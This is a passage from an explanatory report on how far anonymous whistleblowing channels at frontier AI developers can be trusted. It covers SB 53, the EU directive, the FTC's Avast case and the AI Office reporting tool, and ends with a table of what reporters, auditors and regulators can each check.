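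"Confidential" and "anonymous" usually describe different arrangements. If the committee doesn't know who wrote a report, it has no name to keep confidential. Congress may have meant that the committee should keep the contents confidential, or that a hotline vendor could know the name and withhold it. The act defines neither word. When the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the detailed rules in 2003, it chose to let companies set their own procedures.

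Article 6(2) of the EU's whistleblower directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. Article 16 has detailed rules for keeping a known reporter's identity confidential, but the directive sets no standard for how well a channel must protect anonymity. It does protect anonymous reporters who are later identified and suffer retaliation. The legislators evidently expected anonymity to fail sometimes, but they did not require companies to test their channels.

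The California law SB 53 is closest to the 2024 letter. Since January 2026, it has required large developers of frontier models to provide "a reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee may "anonymously disclose" a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, SB 315 in Illinois contains a matching requirement. SB 53 doesn't define anonymity or require a developer to prove it.

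SB 53 defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If Larkfield opened its channel only to them, anyone who received a report would know it came from Ruth's team or a few others like it. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not restrict its anonymous channel in this way. Opening the channel to everyone makes the initial anonymity set larger, even if the content of a report then rules most people out.

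SB 53 also requires a developer to send the reporter monthly updates and to share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. Sharing a report more widely makes it harder to suppress, but it also puts Ruth's text in front of more people who know the company and might recognise her. AIWI observes that OpenAI's policy doesn't explicitly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly sharing. A regulator could use dated records to check whether both happened, which is far easier than checking whether anyone had worked out who wrote a report.

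### Demanding records

An auditor sees what a contract allows, while a regulator can often compel a company to produce documents and its staff to answer questions. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) argues that having an agency with the power to enforce whistleblower protections is as important as the protections themselves.

Under EU law, data protection authorities can audit companies that handle personal data, inspect their premises and fine them. Someone who has used a hotline in the EU can complain to such an authority if she thinks the vendor has mishandled her data. This may be safer than asking EQS directly, since EQS has to tell the customer about such requests. But the authority may also need to contact the customer, so before complaining she should ask the authority how it would protect her identity.

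An official request can expose a reporter. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether Larkfield could have identified Ruth, and asks for the network logs from the Tuesday on which she wrote. Larkfield then knows which day to examine. If the regulator asks for three months of logs instead, Larkfield learns much less. The regulator could also run the matching test with volunteers, without mentioning a real report.

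### Punishing false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated a false promise of anonymity as deception. In February 2024 it announced a case against Avast, which makes antivirus software and browser extensions. According to the complaint, Avast told users that it would transfer their personal information only in aggregate and anonymous form, but sold detailed browsing records to more than 100 companies through a subsidiary called Jumpshot.

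Those records contained no names, but they listed the websites each browser had visited, with exact times, under an identifier unique to that browser. The identifier worked as a pseudonym, and the commission said buyers could trace some of the records back to individuals. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising.

A hotline vendor that secretly kept identifying records could in principle face a similar case. But the commission mainly protects consumers, and Ruth isn't the vendor's customer. The commission might find it easier to act on a claim that EQS or NAVEX makes in its advertising than on one that OpenAI makes to its own staff.

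Another limitation is that a regulator can punish a false claim only after someone discovers it is false. Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, after journalists obtained leaked documents, and the commission's case came four years later. The prospect of a penalty may still deter a vendor from lying, but the penalty would come too late to help a reporter who had already lost her job.

SB 53 itself bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its management of catastrophic risk or its compliance with the safety framework that the law requires it to publish. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A false claim about a hotline might violate this ban if the framework described the hotline.

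Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework serves this legal purpose and its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The commitment to anonymous reporting of noncompliance appears in the voluntary policy, so it is unclear whether a false statement about that hotline would break the rule on frameworks. The ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk might cover it instead.

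Regulators can also act more easily on a precise claim than a vague one. A log could disprove OpenAI's claim about metadata, but almost nothing could disprove Google DeepMind's claim to have "technical protections". The threat of punishment therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, unless a law or customer requires them to be specific.

### When the regulator runs the channel

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act directly to its AI Office. The tool is meant for people with a professional connection to an AI model provider, such as employees. The Commission promises encryption certified by outside bodies, and an inbox through which the AI Office can ask questions without compromising a reporter's anonymity.

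If the AI Act applies to Larkfield's model, this channel has clear advantages for Ruth. The AI Office doesn't control her laptop or the office network, doesn't know who attended the meeting, and gains nothing from punishing her. But the Office has no obvious way to confirm that an anonymous writer works at Larkfield, and she still has to trust whoever runs the server.

The tool's web address suggests that it runs on EQS's Integrity Line. If so, the Commission uses the same vendor as OpenAI, and its promise depends partly on whether EQS discards network addresses, which certified encryption would not prove. If Larkfield also used Integrity Line and Ruth reported to both, EQS would handle both reports. Any connection data it kept could help link them, even though neither recipient could see the other's system.

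As the customer, the Commission can presumably audit EQS. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, can demand access to the Commission's records and premises, but it does not appear to have published an inspection of the tool. An employee who uses the tool therefore relies on the Commission's promise, as she would rely on Larkfield's at work, though the Commission has much less to gain than Larkfield from misusing what an audit finds.

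### Which properties each party can check

The table assumes an auditor with full access to the vendor's systems and a regulator with legal power to demand records from both the vendor and the employer, but few reporters can count on either.

| Property | The reporter | An auditor | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of a known name | Can read the rules, but can't see who opens her file | Can check access rights and records of who opened the file, but not conversations | Can also question staff and punish a proven breach |
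| Anonymity towards the vendor | Can't check what it stores, but can use Tor to hide her address | Can check settings and search for a known address on the day | Can also demand contracts, older records and backups |
| Anonymity towards the employer's own systems | Can't see its logs, but can avoid its devices and network | Can run a matching test if the employer agrees | Can demand the logs, at some risk of exposing the reporter |
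| Anonymity towards readers of the report | Can judge roughly how many people know each detail | Can't check what readers infer | Can question readers, but can't confirm what they suspect |
| Unlinkability between cases | Can check that each case has a new number | Can check whether stored data connects the cases, but not whether readers connect them | Can also compare records held by different recipients |
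| Proof of membership by ring signature | Can check that her signature is valid and her key is listed | Can compare the list of keys with staff records | Can check the signature and demand staff records to test the list |
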